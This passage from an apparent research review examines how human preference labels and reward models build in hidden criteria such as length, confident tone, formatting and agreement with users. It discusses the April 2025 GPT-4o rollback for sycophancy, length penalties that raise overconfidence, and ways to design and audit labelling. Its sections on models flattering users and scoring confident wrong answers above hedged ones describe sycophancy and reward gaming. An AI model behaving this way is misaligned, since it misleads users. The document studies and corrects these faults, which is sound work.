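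To test whether these gaps predict behaviour, the researchers used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher on average, and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence for the link between rewards and behaviour. However, the experiment didn't measure raters' preferences, so the link between labels and rewards rests on the mathematics, which assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern.

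Shapira and colleagues also suggest, but haven't tested, that labels will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. Voters in Chatbot Arena and raters in Community Alignment both judge answers to their own messages, but only the Arena voters clearly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, so the effect, if it exists, must also depend on other factors.

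### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-known case in a deployed product involved user feedback. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the update had made the model too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

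The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that such feedback can favour agreeable answers and that the update's combined changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

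Adding a new reward signal could make the combined reward favour flattery without any change to the old signal. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a frank one, while the feedback reward scores it 0.3 higher. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight and the feedback reward has 20%, the combined reward favours the frank answer by 0.10. If the weights are equal, it favours the flattering answer by 0.05. These numbers are only illustrative, because OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights or scores.

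The case is limited evidence about pairwise labels. A thumbs-up rates one answer without comparing it with another, and only some users give one. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but several may have contributed to the problem. Outsiders can't check how much the thumbs data mattered.

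Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and OpenAI's other behavioural tests generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. If users' approval favours agreeable answers, a trial that measures approval is likely to have the same bias as a reward trained on it, so the trial can't serve as an independent check on the reward.

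### Moving the problem to another attribute

A developer who finds that a reward model favours long answers can subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth and colleagues show that this may only redirect training towards another attribute, an effect they call reward bias substitution. It can happen because attributes such as length, confidence and agreement occur together in a model's answers, so changing the reward for one also changes how often the others appear.

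In their main experiment, they trained a small version of Llama 3.2 against a leading open reward model, using the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. For every 100 tokens (words or word fragments) in an answer, they subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from its reward. They ran each setting four times.

| Measure after training | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
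| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well its confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only with those would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, which shows that the penalty caused the changes.

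Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to the length penalty discouraging hedging. Phrases that express doubt make an answer longer, and reward models already tend to score them poorly, so the penalty further encourages the language model to drop them. This is plausible, but the rise in confidence was small compared with the fall in accuracy. Another explanation is that shorter answers left the model less room to work out the facts before reaching a conclusion. The experiment also covers only one language model and one reward model. Training with a penalty on unjustified confidence as well as length would help distinguish the two explanations.

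Penalising length could also favour sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. After allowing for the model and the prompt, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, perhaps because telling people they were right takes less explanation than telling them why they were wrong. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy, so nobody has yet demonstrated this risk in training.

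The direction of the shift depends on the language model as well as the reward model. In a simplified version of the problem, in which all attributes vary on the same scale and the reward is a weighted sum of them, removing one unit of reward for length changes the average level of confidence by

change in confidence = −ρ/β

where ρ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's answers. If longer answers are less confident (ρ = −0.5), removing the reward for length makes the model more confident. If the two are unrelated, confidence stays the same. Lamparth and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that a test on a fixed set of answers can't always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows every answer's true quality. The fixed answers needn't show how attributes go together in the answers that the language model will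 write.

One published correction for length reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across a large set of answers to many prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, it left the four most capable reward models scoring shorter ones higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias. Training and best-of-N selection compare answers to the same prompt, so the second result is the one that affects behaviour.

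Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve showed that the trained model had improved, but they measured too few of the other attributes that might have changed. The researchers recommend testing a correction with at least two starting models and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy after optimisation.

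### Inherited and newly created faults

A reward model can learn a fault from raters or develop one that raters never had. Better raters would fix only the first kind. Researchers can look for the source of a fault by comparing what people choose in matched pairs, what the training labels favour, and what the reward model scores higher.

| People in matched pairs | Training labels | Reward model | Likely source |
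|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the attribute | Favour it | Favours it | Inherited from raters |
| Don't favour it | Favour it | Favours it | A confound in the data |
| Don't favour it | Don't favour it | Favours it | The reward model's training or the model it was built on |
| Favour it | Favour it | Penalises it | Overcorrection |

List structure in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* belongs in the first row, and jargon probably belongs in the second. The table isn't conclusive in every case, because people who judge matched pairs may have different tastes from those who labelled the training data. An inherited preference may also be reasonable, as a preference for lists often is.

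The preference for bold type that Zhang and colleagues found before adding any biased pairs may be an example of the third row. They had removed the pairs containing bold type, so the reward model couldn't have learned the preference directly from the labels. It might have acquired the preference from the language model it was built on, or generalised from a related attribute. The evidence is weak, because with 200 test pairs, 57.5% is only about two standard errors from an even split.

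The evidence for overcorrection is stronger. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. A reward model that scored answers only on correctness would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not it was padded. An older model preferred the correct answer much more often when it was padded, which is the familiar length bias. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that bias, preferred it less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Raters who like long answers can't have caused this fault, and asking them to value brevity more would probably make it worse.

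The source of reward models' bias against uncertainty is harder to identify. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and found that all five reward models scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models may have learned this bias from human raters, since crowd workers also missed more errors in confident answers. But Fein and colleagues collected no human judgements of the same pairs, and hedged answers in the training data may simply have been worse.

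The reward models were also sensitive to the order of the answer options and to how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The sensitivity to style could come from the labels even if no rater cared about style. If one language model usually writes better answers, its typical phrasing will appear more often in the answers raters prefer, and a reward model can learn to recognise that phrasing instead of the quality.

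Fein and colleagues tried to remove these faults without new labels. They averaged the reward model's internal activations for answers with and without an attribute, took the difference between the two averages, and removed that component before the model computed its score. This reduced the biases involving length, uncertainty and order, but sycophancy and sensitivity to style persisted. A fault that is easy to remove this way could still have come from raters, so the method is more useful for repairing faults than for finding their causes.

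Researchers disagree about where sycophancy comes from. Shapira and colleagues attribute it to human preferences, not to a failure of reward modelling, and their theory supports this when the reward model fits those preferences well. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues found reward models that favoured sycophantic answers no more often than people did but did not always favour the same ones. This suggests that the labels and the reward model's training both contribute.

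Misidentifying the source of a reward model's bias can lead to the wrong fix. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer had been rewritten to show one of the five features. Disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness, the features on which the models had departed furthest from human choices. The models already favoured lists and sycophancy no more often than people did, and for these features the same retraining raised disagreement, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

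## Designing the comparison: answer pairs, instructions and questions

A developer who finds that raters rely on a hidden criterion can change the task before collecting more labels, by choosing different answer pairs, instructions or questions, or by changing how much time and help raters get. Researchers have measured how some of these choices affect people's labels, and how a few affect trained reward models. Others are common practice, but nobody has measured their effects separately.

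### Balancing the answer pairs

Labels carry information only about attributes that differ between the answers, so a developer who wants to learn about correctness needs pairs in which one answer is more correct and the other attributes don't predict which one. In the earlier worked example, the correct answer was longer in 60 of 100 pairs, and the longer answer won 58% of the time although raters ignored length. If the correct answer is longer in exactly 50 pairs, the longer answer wins 45 of those and 5 of the other 50, or 50% overall, so scoring length doesn't help a reward model predict the labels.

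The developer could instead give both answers in every pair the same length and formatting. Length and layout then can't influence raters, but the labels can't correct a preference for either that the reward model gets from elsewhere. Balancing across pairs avoids this problem, because short correct answers beat long wrong ones as often as long correct answers beat short wrong ones.

Raters who like long answers will still favour them after balancing, but the developer can now detect this preference because the correct answer will win more often when it is the longer one.

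Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, tested balanced training data on a different cue, hints in the prompt. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after a misleading hint. They took one correct and one wrong answer to each question and attached the same pair to four versions of the prompt: with the misleading hint, with a correct hint, with irrelevant text and with nothing added. They then trained the model on all four versions by direct preference optimisation.

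Before training, misleading hints overturned 35.0% of the answers a small Qwen model could get right alone. After training, they overturned 16.3%, and accuracy didn't fall on the other three kinds of prompt. Training only on the prompts with misleading hints made a small Llama model slightly better at resisting them but much worse at using correct ones. Unmatched pairs also gave substantially worse results. The experiment took its labels from answer keys and had no reward model, so it is only indirect evidence about human comparisons. But if a developer collects labels to reduce sycophancy and the agreeing answer is wrong in every pair, a reward model can similarly learn to penalise agreement itself.

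Balancing requires the developer to know, or guess, which answer is better before raters see the pair. This is easy for a mathematics problem with a known result and hard for relationship advice. Balancing by discarding pairs also wastes material. In the worked example, the developer would have to drop 20 of the 100 pairs.

### Ranking the criteria

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) told raters to prioritize, in order, following the user's instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. Two of their rules address the cues of confidence and agreement. Raters should prefer the response that expresses uncertainty when a question has no definite answer, and the one that challenges the premise when a question rests on a false one.

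The list also includes layout as a criterion. In one example for raters, both answers explain photosynthesis correctly, and the winner is slightly better for its style, formatting and additional facts. A reward model trained on such labels should learn to favour good formatting, because the developer asked for it.

A strict ranking of criteria can produce odd results. If correctness always came first, an answer with one trivial slip would lose to an error-free answer that nobody could follow. Wang and colleagues avoided this in HelpSteer3 by putting overall helpfulness first, but this leaves more to the rater's judgment.

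It is hard to tell how much such instructions change raters' choices. Even with the ranked list, HelpSteer2's raters agreed only moderately before any filtering, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. HelpSteer3 gave raters of programming answers extra instructions to check whether the code contained enough comments. Their written reasons mentioned length or detail in 38.0% of cases, compared with 31.3% for general prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the instructions, but length or detail may be an issue more often in programming answers. A better test would give the same pairs to two groups of raters, only one of which had the extra instructions.

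*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* added a sentence to its AI judges' prompt to reduce length bias. All four judges made the same decision as before at least 97% of the time, although two of them had strongly favoured longer answers. People may respond differently, but a developer shouldn't assume that telling raters to ignore length will make them do so.

### What written principles leave open

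Principles can conflict or fail to cover a case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A chatbot could try to be medically accurate, refer the user to a doctor, or reduce the user's anxiety. Raters who accept all three principles but rank them differently will prefer different answers.

To measure how often this happens, Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles from an earlier project on chatbot values, such as respecting human rights and being helpful. They applied these to two datasets of human preferences, the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair, if either, followed each principle better. The researchers then sorted the pairs into three groups:

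- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one answer and some the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

The principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of pairs, and a rater then has to decide which principle matters more. When neither answer is better under the principles, a rater who must choose has to use some other criterion.

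Raters also chose against the consensus among the principles in 28.9% of the HH-RLHF pairs that had one, and in 14.4% of such pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues go too far in calling these choices arbitrary, because they had chosen the principles themselves, and Anthropic had largely let HH-RLHF's raters use their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmless". A single principle can also form a consensus if the other 20 don't favor either answer, and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of the principles. When GPT-4o chose between the answers, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, presumably because it had also applied the principles.

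The results are more useful for judging what a longer list of instructions could achieve. Adding principles covers more pairs but creates more conflicts, and narrowing the principles to reduce those conflicts leaves more pairs uncovered. Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges, who also need discretion but have to explain their decisions and build on precedents. They propose recording discretionary decisions and the reasons for them in datasets. A developer could then turn difficult cases into examples for later raters, though they haven't tested this.

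### Separate ratings for each attribute

A developer can also ask raters about each attribute separately. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 raters in the United States scored answers one at a time for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 kept these five scales and added a direct comparison. HelpSteer3's raters also ticked boxes for specific faults, such as missing information, repetition or an unjustified refusal. If a rater prefers the answer they scored lower for correctness, the developer can see that something other than correctness decided the comparison.

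*HelpSteer* argues that rating answers takes less work than comparing them, because the work grows in proportion to the number of answers. Nine answers to a prompt need nine ratings but form 36 pairs. Counting pairs overstates the difference in work, because raters can rank all nine answers at once, as Ouyang and colleagues had them do.

Ratings don't capture some small differences between answers. In HelpSteer2, when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Overall, the difference in helpfulness scores correlated strongly (0.90) with which answer raters preferred and by how much. But the same people rated the answers just before comparing them, and many probably tried to make their preferences match their ratings.

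A rater who likes an answer may also score it highly on every scale, so the separate scores reflect a single overall impression. This seemed to happen with the error marks in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*.

Wang and colleagues tested which of HelpSteer2's labels produce the best reward model. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B and scored them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks, each with a better and a worse answer.

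| Labels used for training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

For the weighted versions, they multiplied the usual Bradley–Terry loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

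loss = −m · log P(chosen answer preferred)

Ratings and comparisons were about equally useful, and using both worked best. Keeping the strength of each preference raised the score by 1.2 points, which is a reason not to reduce the scale to "chosen" and "rejected". The four extra attributes didn't improve the score.

These differences are small, and the benchmark, RewardBench, has since lost credibility. In their HelpSteer3 paper, Wang and colleagues point out that the best models were close to the maximum score and that the benchmark has artefacts. For example, its correct mathematics answers are formatted differently from its incorrect ones, so a reward model could score well by recognising the format. The scores also don't show whether separate ratings made the reward models rely less on length or tone.

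Raters can compare answers on each attribute instead of scoring them. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for which answer is more helpful and which is safer, as well as a general preference. Buyl and colleagues used each kind of label to rank their 21 principles. The general-preference ranking ordered 25.6% of the pairs of principles differently from the helpfulness ranking and 32.1% differently from the safety ranking, so the general preference doesn't simply reproduce either attribute. Both percentages have standard errors of about 4 points, so the difference between them is only weak evidence that helpfulness counted for more.

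### Lawyers, rubrics and direct comparison

A rubric takes this separation further, with criteria written for each task. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics against direct comparison on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting arguments against a brief or checking a contract for clauses triggered by a change of ownership. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task. The raters were 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience. Eleven worked at two large American firms, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company.

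To compare the methods, the researchers needed answers whose relative quality didn't depend on either method. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels ("excellent", "good" and "intermediate") by changing the instructions for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. They generated 50 versions at each level for every task. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience found the differences realistic.

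For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. Lawyers alternated between the methods from task to task and could skip tasks outside their field. The researchers collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Direct comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| How often the answer from the higher level won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
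| Average correlation with the intended ranking | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The correlation looks stronger than the win rate because it combines many judgements. Lawyers compared each pair of levels about 17 times per task. If each lawyer had a 67% chance of choosing the higher level, a majority of 17 would choose it about 93% of the time.

The researchers also examined why the rubrics did so poorly. On about three quarters of the criteria, answers from different levels received the same number of points. On the rest, the answer from the higher level usually received more.

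However, the answer from the higher quality level was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a rater who always picked the longer answer would have outperformed the lawyers. The researchers therefore ran a follow-up with 12 of the original lawyers and 300 pairs they had already judged. They kept the excellent answer in each pair and regenerated the weaker one to reverse the length difference, making the weaker answer longer by about the same number of words. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

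Yang and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how much of the original preference was associated with length. L is the contribution of length, and Q is the contribution of everything else:

win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

Half the difference between the two win rates gives L = 13.3 points, which leaves Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few lawyers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 94%.

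The calculation assumes that being longer helps an excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that regenerating the weaker answer changed nothing relevant except its length. The second assumption is doubtful because a model told to write far more may add useful analysis, in which case L includes some real quality. It may also add padding that lawyers dislike, which would make L too small. The 66% is therefore an estimate of the share of the preference associated with length, not the share due to bias.

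Under the model, excellent answers would win 57.0% of comparisons at equal length, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. We can't calculate how much of the advantage of direct comparison would remain, because the two figures come from different sets of pairs and the follow-up didn't include rubric scores. We could have calculated it if the pairs had been balanced from the start.

### The case against prescribing too much

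The result still supports a serious objection to detailed instructions. Experts may recognise qualities that nobody thought to write down, and a rubric directs attention away from anything it omits. Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers, for example, notice persuasive force and strategic judgement but find them hard to list in advance.

Rubrics can also give credit for mentioning an issue without explaining it. If a criterion gives a point for identifying a relevant clause, an answer that only mentions the clause gets the same point as one that explains how it could make the deal fail. The many tied criteria are consistent with this, though they could also reflect a poor match between these rubrics and the six qualities the researchers varied. A language model trained on such scores could learn to mention relevant issues without explaining them.

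However, the evidence that comparison draws on unstated expertise is weak. If it did, the most senior lawyers should have benefited most from judging freely, but the advantage of comparison over rubrics was smallest among them. Comparing two answers may be easier than scoring one, as Yang and colleagues also suggest. Raters may also compare answers faster because they rely on shortcuts such as answer length.

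Developers can set the priorities that are theirs to decide, such as accuracy before style, and let experts judge what makes a legal argument persuasive. Yang and colleagues propose giving raters a rubric to consult while they compare answers, without asking them to score the answers against it. This might draw raters' attention to omissions without limiting their verdict to the listed criteria, but Yang and colleagues haven't tested it.

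### Ties and pairs that a rater cannot judge

HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 don't let raters mark two answers as equally good. Wang and colleagues wanted to stop raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look for small differences. But when two answers are equally good, a forced choice depends on some other difference between them, such as length. Suppose the answers are equally good in 20% of pairs, and raters choose the longer one in 70% of those. Even if length has no effect on the other pairs, so that the longer answer wins half of them, it will win 54% of all pairs.

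The HelpSteer rule of preferring the shorter of two tied answers makes the tie-breaker explicit, but it adds a small preference for brevity to the labels. Ties can remain even when each rater has to choose. In HelpSteer2, 22% of pairs averaged out to no preference because raters disagreed, and the researchers excluded those pairs from training.

A developer who allows ties doesn't have to discard them. In 1970, the statistician Roger Davidson extended the Bradley–Terry model to include them:

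P(A preferred) = exp(r_A) / D

P(tie) = ν · exp((r_A + r_B)/2) / D

D = exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + ν · exp((r_A + r_B)/2)

The parameter ν controls how common ties are. The formula makes a tie most likely when the scores are equal, so training on a recorded tie moves the two answers' scores closer together. If the answers differ only in length, a tie is direct evidence against rewarding length.

"I cannot judge" differs from a tie because the rater doesn't know whether the answers are equal. HelpSteer3 handles some of these cases by assigning tasks to suitable raters. For example, general raters must skip tasks that require programming, and a separate group with software experience judges them. The option "neither response is valid" covers pairs in which both answers are too poor for the choice to matter.

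Raters may use such options to avoid work. The data may also lose difficult pairs, which are often the most useful for training a reward model. A developer can send skipped pairs to a specialist instead of dropping them.

### Asking which features mattered

A single comparison reveals little about a rater's reasons. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and length, and the winning answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer. The choice shows only that the two weights add up to more than zero. If the rater also reports that accuracy mattered and length didn't, the developer has a separate clue about each weight.

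*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that asks people which features of an example they prefer, as well as which example they prefer. On simple image and text problems where the reward was a weighted sum of features, the method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons. The paper also reports an experiment in which people foraged for mushrooms. The features of a mushroom are easy to see and name, but a rater comparing AI answers may not know that a confident tone influenced them.

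A language model classified the written reasons that raters gave in HelpSteer2 by what they mentioned. Only 0.3% of the reasons mentioned an authoritative tone, and 0.3% mentioned agreement with a view the user had stated. Both features were among the stronger predictors of raters' choices in Sharma and colleagues' analysis of HH-RLHF. The datasets differ, but the contrast suggests that developers should give raters specific features to consider instead of waiting for raters to mention them.

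Collecting raters' reasons may not improve a reward model. Wang and colleagues trained one model to write a rater's justification before naming the winner, and it scored 88.1 on RewardBench. The same kind of model scored 90.0 when trained only to name the winner. The dataset was small and raters wrote in any form they liked, so structured reasons might work better. Even if reasons don't help training directly, they can help a developer find out what went wrong with a label.

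### Sources, time, expertise and training

Raters can't put correctness first if they have no way to check it. HelpSteer3's raters are allowed to use a search engine but not a language model. But a search engine helps little if raters are in a hurry, like the crowd workers who missed most errors in confident answers.

Experts can hurry too. In half of the comparisons in *JudgmentBench*, one answer was at least 595 words longer than the other, which is more than most people read in two minutes. The lawyers saw each answer in two comparisons, so they didn't have to reread everything, but many probably skimmed. The time limit didn't cause the hurry, since Yang and colleagues had encouraged them to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation. A developer may have to require raters to show that they checked, for example by giving the sentence in a source that settles the question.

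Expert raters are expensive. Yang and colleagues value their lawyers' time at about $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgement, although many worked without charge. HelpSteer3 used more than 6,400 raters and required a relevant degree for science questions, software experience for programming and fluency for other languages. Its reward models performed well, but the prompts and answers were also new, so the design can't show how much the raters' qualifications contributed.

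Training can make raters more consistent, but it can also teach them the trainer's habits. For the original HelpSteer, raters had to complete a course and pass trial assignments before joining. HelpSteer3 used two companies to manage its raters. Scale AI's raters most often called one answer "better", while Translated's raters gave more cautious verdicts that tended to average near zero. Wang and colleagues suspect Scale AI may have taught its raters, intentionally or not, to give stronger judgements. But Translated handled only the multilingual prompts, which may have been easier and produced more similar answers. To separate the two explanations, both companies' raters would have to judge some of the same pairs.

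### How far researchers have tested each practice

The table covers the studies discussed above. "In use" means that developers have collected labels this way without isolating the effect of the practice.

| Practice | On people's labels | On trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing or balancing length | Tested: reversing it changed lawyers' choices | Balanced pairs tested only on language models, with a different cue |
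| Ranked criteria | In use | In use |
| Separate ratings | Tested: they closely match comparisons | Tested: about as useful as comparisons |
| Strength of preference | In use | Tested: a small improvement |
| Rubric instead of comparison | Tested: recovered the intended order less well | Not tested in *JudgmentBench* |
| Rubric as an aid to comparison | Proposed | Proposed |
| Ties and "cannot judge" | In use | In use, usually by excluding these pairs |
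| Feature questions | Tested on mushrooms | Tested on simple reward problems |
| Written reasons | In use | Tested: worse than the bare label |
| Sources, expertise and rater training | In use | In use |

### One prompt under two protocols

Suppose a user writes, "I boil my tap water for five minutes to get the lead out. Is that long enough?" Answer A has three headings and 200 words. It confidently recommends ten minutes, which could harm someone, and explains how to cool and store the water. Answer B correctly explains in two sentences that boiling doesn't remove lead and recommends a filter certified for the purpose.

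Suppose 100 raters see answers A and B and are asked only "Which is better?", and A wins by 55 votes to 45. The developer can't tell whether raters believed A or merely liked its layout, but the reward model learns to score A higher either way.

A revised protocol could include questions on which answer is more accurate, which is clearer, and which is better overall, with options for a tie and "I cannot judge". The same 100 raters might respond as follows.

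| Raters | More accurate | Clearer | Better overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | A | A |
| 15 | Cannot judge | A | A |
| 10 | B | A | A |
| 45 | B | Tie | B |

The overall vote is still 55 to 45 for A, but B wins on accuracy by 55 to 30. The developer can now label accuracy and clarity separately, and can see that A's supporters don't all need the same help. The 30 who believed A need a reliable source on lead in drinking water. The 15 who couldn't judge need the same source, or a colleague who knows the subject. The 10 who knew that B was right need an instruction that accuracy comes first. A feature question could then ask raters to mark the sentence that most affected their choice. If many of A's supporters mark the advice to boil the water for ten minutes, they probably believed it.

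Raters' answers to these questions depend on their accounts of their own judgement, so the developer should also vary the pair. Other raters could compare B's advice, expanded to 200 words with headings, with a two-sentence version of A. If B's share of the overall vote rose from 45% to 75%, the change in length and layout would be the likely cause, whatever reasons the raters gave. Changing length and layout separately would show which mattered more.

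The revised protocol is an illustration, and its effect on a reward model would need testing. It would also cost more. If each judgement took three times as long, the same budget would buy a third as many judgements. A developer could reserve the protocol for factual questions and use a simpler comparison for requests such as birthday poems, where there is little to verify.

The extra questions may also change which answer raters prefer overall. A rater who has just judged accuracy will probably give it more weight than a user who reads the answer quickly. To measure this effect, the developer could ask a random group of raters only which answer is better overall, and compare their choices with those of raters who answered every question.

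## Checking and correcting labels after collection

Many developers train on comparisons that someone else collected, or that they can't afford to collect again. They can look for hidden criteria in the labels and try to correct for them, but someone has to decide which of the raters' preferences shouldn't count.

### An audit in five steps

To begin an audit of existing labels, the developer measures a range of attributes in both answers of every pair and fits the regression described earlier, controlling for length and, where possible, correctness. This produces a list of attributes that predict the raters' choices. Movva and colleagues treat such a list as a starting point and recommend reading pairs that show an attribute to different degrees. The developer should keep an attribute on the list even if it probably didn't cause the choices, because a reward model can still learn it.

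Second, raters judge some pairs again with the answers in the opposite order. In *PARIKSHA*, researchers repeated 10% of the comparisons this way, and people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average. A delay between the two judgments makes raters less likely to remember their first verdict. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reversed the order after a long delay, and no rating on its five-point scale moved by more than one point.

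The inconsistent repeats can reveal a preference for one side of the screen. Suppose raters repeat 200 pairs with the sides swapped and choose a different answer in 40. If they picked the left answer both times in 30 of those pairs and the right answer both times in only 10, they probably favour the left, because careless mistakes would produce about 20 of each. Consistent verdicts don't rule out other hidden criteria, since a rater who always chose the longer answer would also be consistent.

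Third, the developer adds matched pairs for the most suspicious attributes and mixes them with ordinary pairs so that raters treat them the same way. The single difference in a matched pair stands out, so it should usually have at least as much influence there as in an ordinary comparison. If the matched pairs show a much smaller effect than the regression did, a confound probably explains the difference. It also helps to include a few pairs of identical answers to check whether raters notice, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* did. If the project doesn't allow ties, these pairs also show whether raters favour one side.

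If the original raters are no longer available, the developer needs new raters for the second and third steps. The new raters' results may not apply exactly to the old labels, even if both groups follow the same instructions.

Fourth, the developer tests whether an attribute matters more to some raters than to others. Movva and colleagues compare their usual regression with one that adds an adjustment for each group:

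P(A preferred) = σ(α + (β + δ_g)·z + γ·Δlength)

Here β is the attribute's general effect and δ_g is how far group g departs from it. The extra parameters always improve the fit a little, so the researchers use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The groups can be countries, age bands, contractors, or fast and slow voters. If slower voters rely less on a confident tone, for example, faster voters may be using tone as a substitute for checking.

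Finally, the developer decides which effects are unwanted. The developer can't determine this from the statistics, because a preference for lists, for example, may match what users want. The developer can show raters some of the affected pairs again, point out the attribute or the missed error, and ask whether they would still make the same choice. It is best to decide before seeing which correction gives the highest benchmark score.

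### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose raters choose the answer with some attribute with probability p when everything else is equal. The number of independent labels needed to distinguish p from an even split is approximately

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real tilt. For p = 0.52, the numerator is 1.40 and the denominator is 0.02, so n is about 4,900.

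An audit usually needs more labels, because labels from the same rater aren't independent. As with raters who share working conditions, the number needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of labels per rater and ρ is the correlation between them. The table uses an assumed correlation of 0.05, which would mean that raters' individual rates of choosing the attribute have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

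| Share choosing the attribute | Independent labels | Total at 20 labels per rater | Total at 200 labels per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 9,600 | 53,700 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,500 | 8,600 |
| 60% | 200 | 380 | 2,100 |

Extra labels from the same people eventually add almost nothing. At this correlation, a developer would need at least about 245 raters to get the equivalent of 4,900 independent labels, however many pairs each rater judged. The adjustment matters more for drawing conclusions about raters in general than for describing what these particular raters did. Several votes on the same pair create a similar problem.

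Other features of an audit also increase the number:

- **Rare attributes.** Only pairs in which the answers differ on the attribute count. Markdown formatting differs in 45% of LMArena's pairs, so a developer would need about 10,900 random pairs to get 4,900 relevant ones.
- **Many attributes.** A developer who tests 32 attributes at the 5% level should expect one or two false alarms even if none of them matters. Dividing the 5% by 32 prevents most of these, but roughly doubles the number of labels needed to detect a 52% tilt, to 10,000.
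- **Group comparisons.** Detecting a difference of 5 points between two groups takes about 1,570 independent labels from each, four times the total needed to tell 55% from an even split.

A small audit can't rule out that an attribute biases raters. If 52% of 500 independent labels on matched pairs favor the answer with bold type, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 56%. That range includes no preference, but also preferences that training could amplify considerably.

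### Reversing votes against refusals

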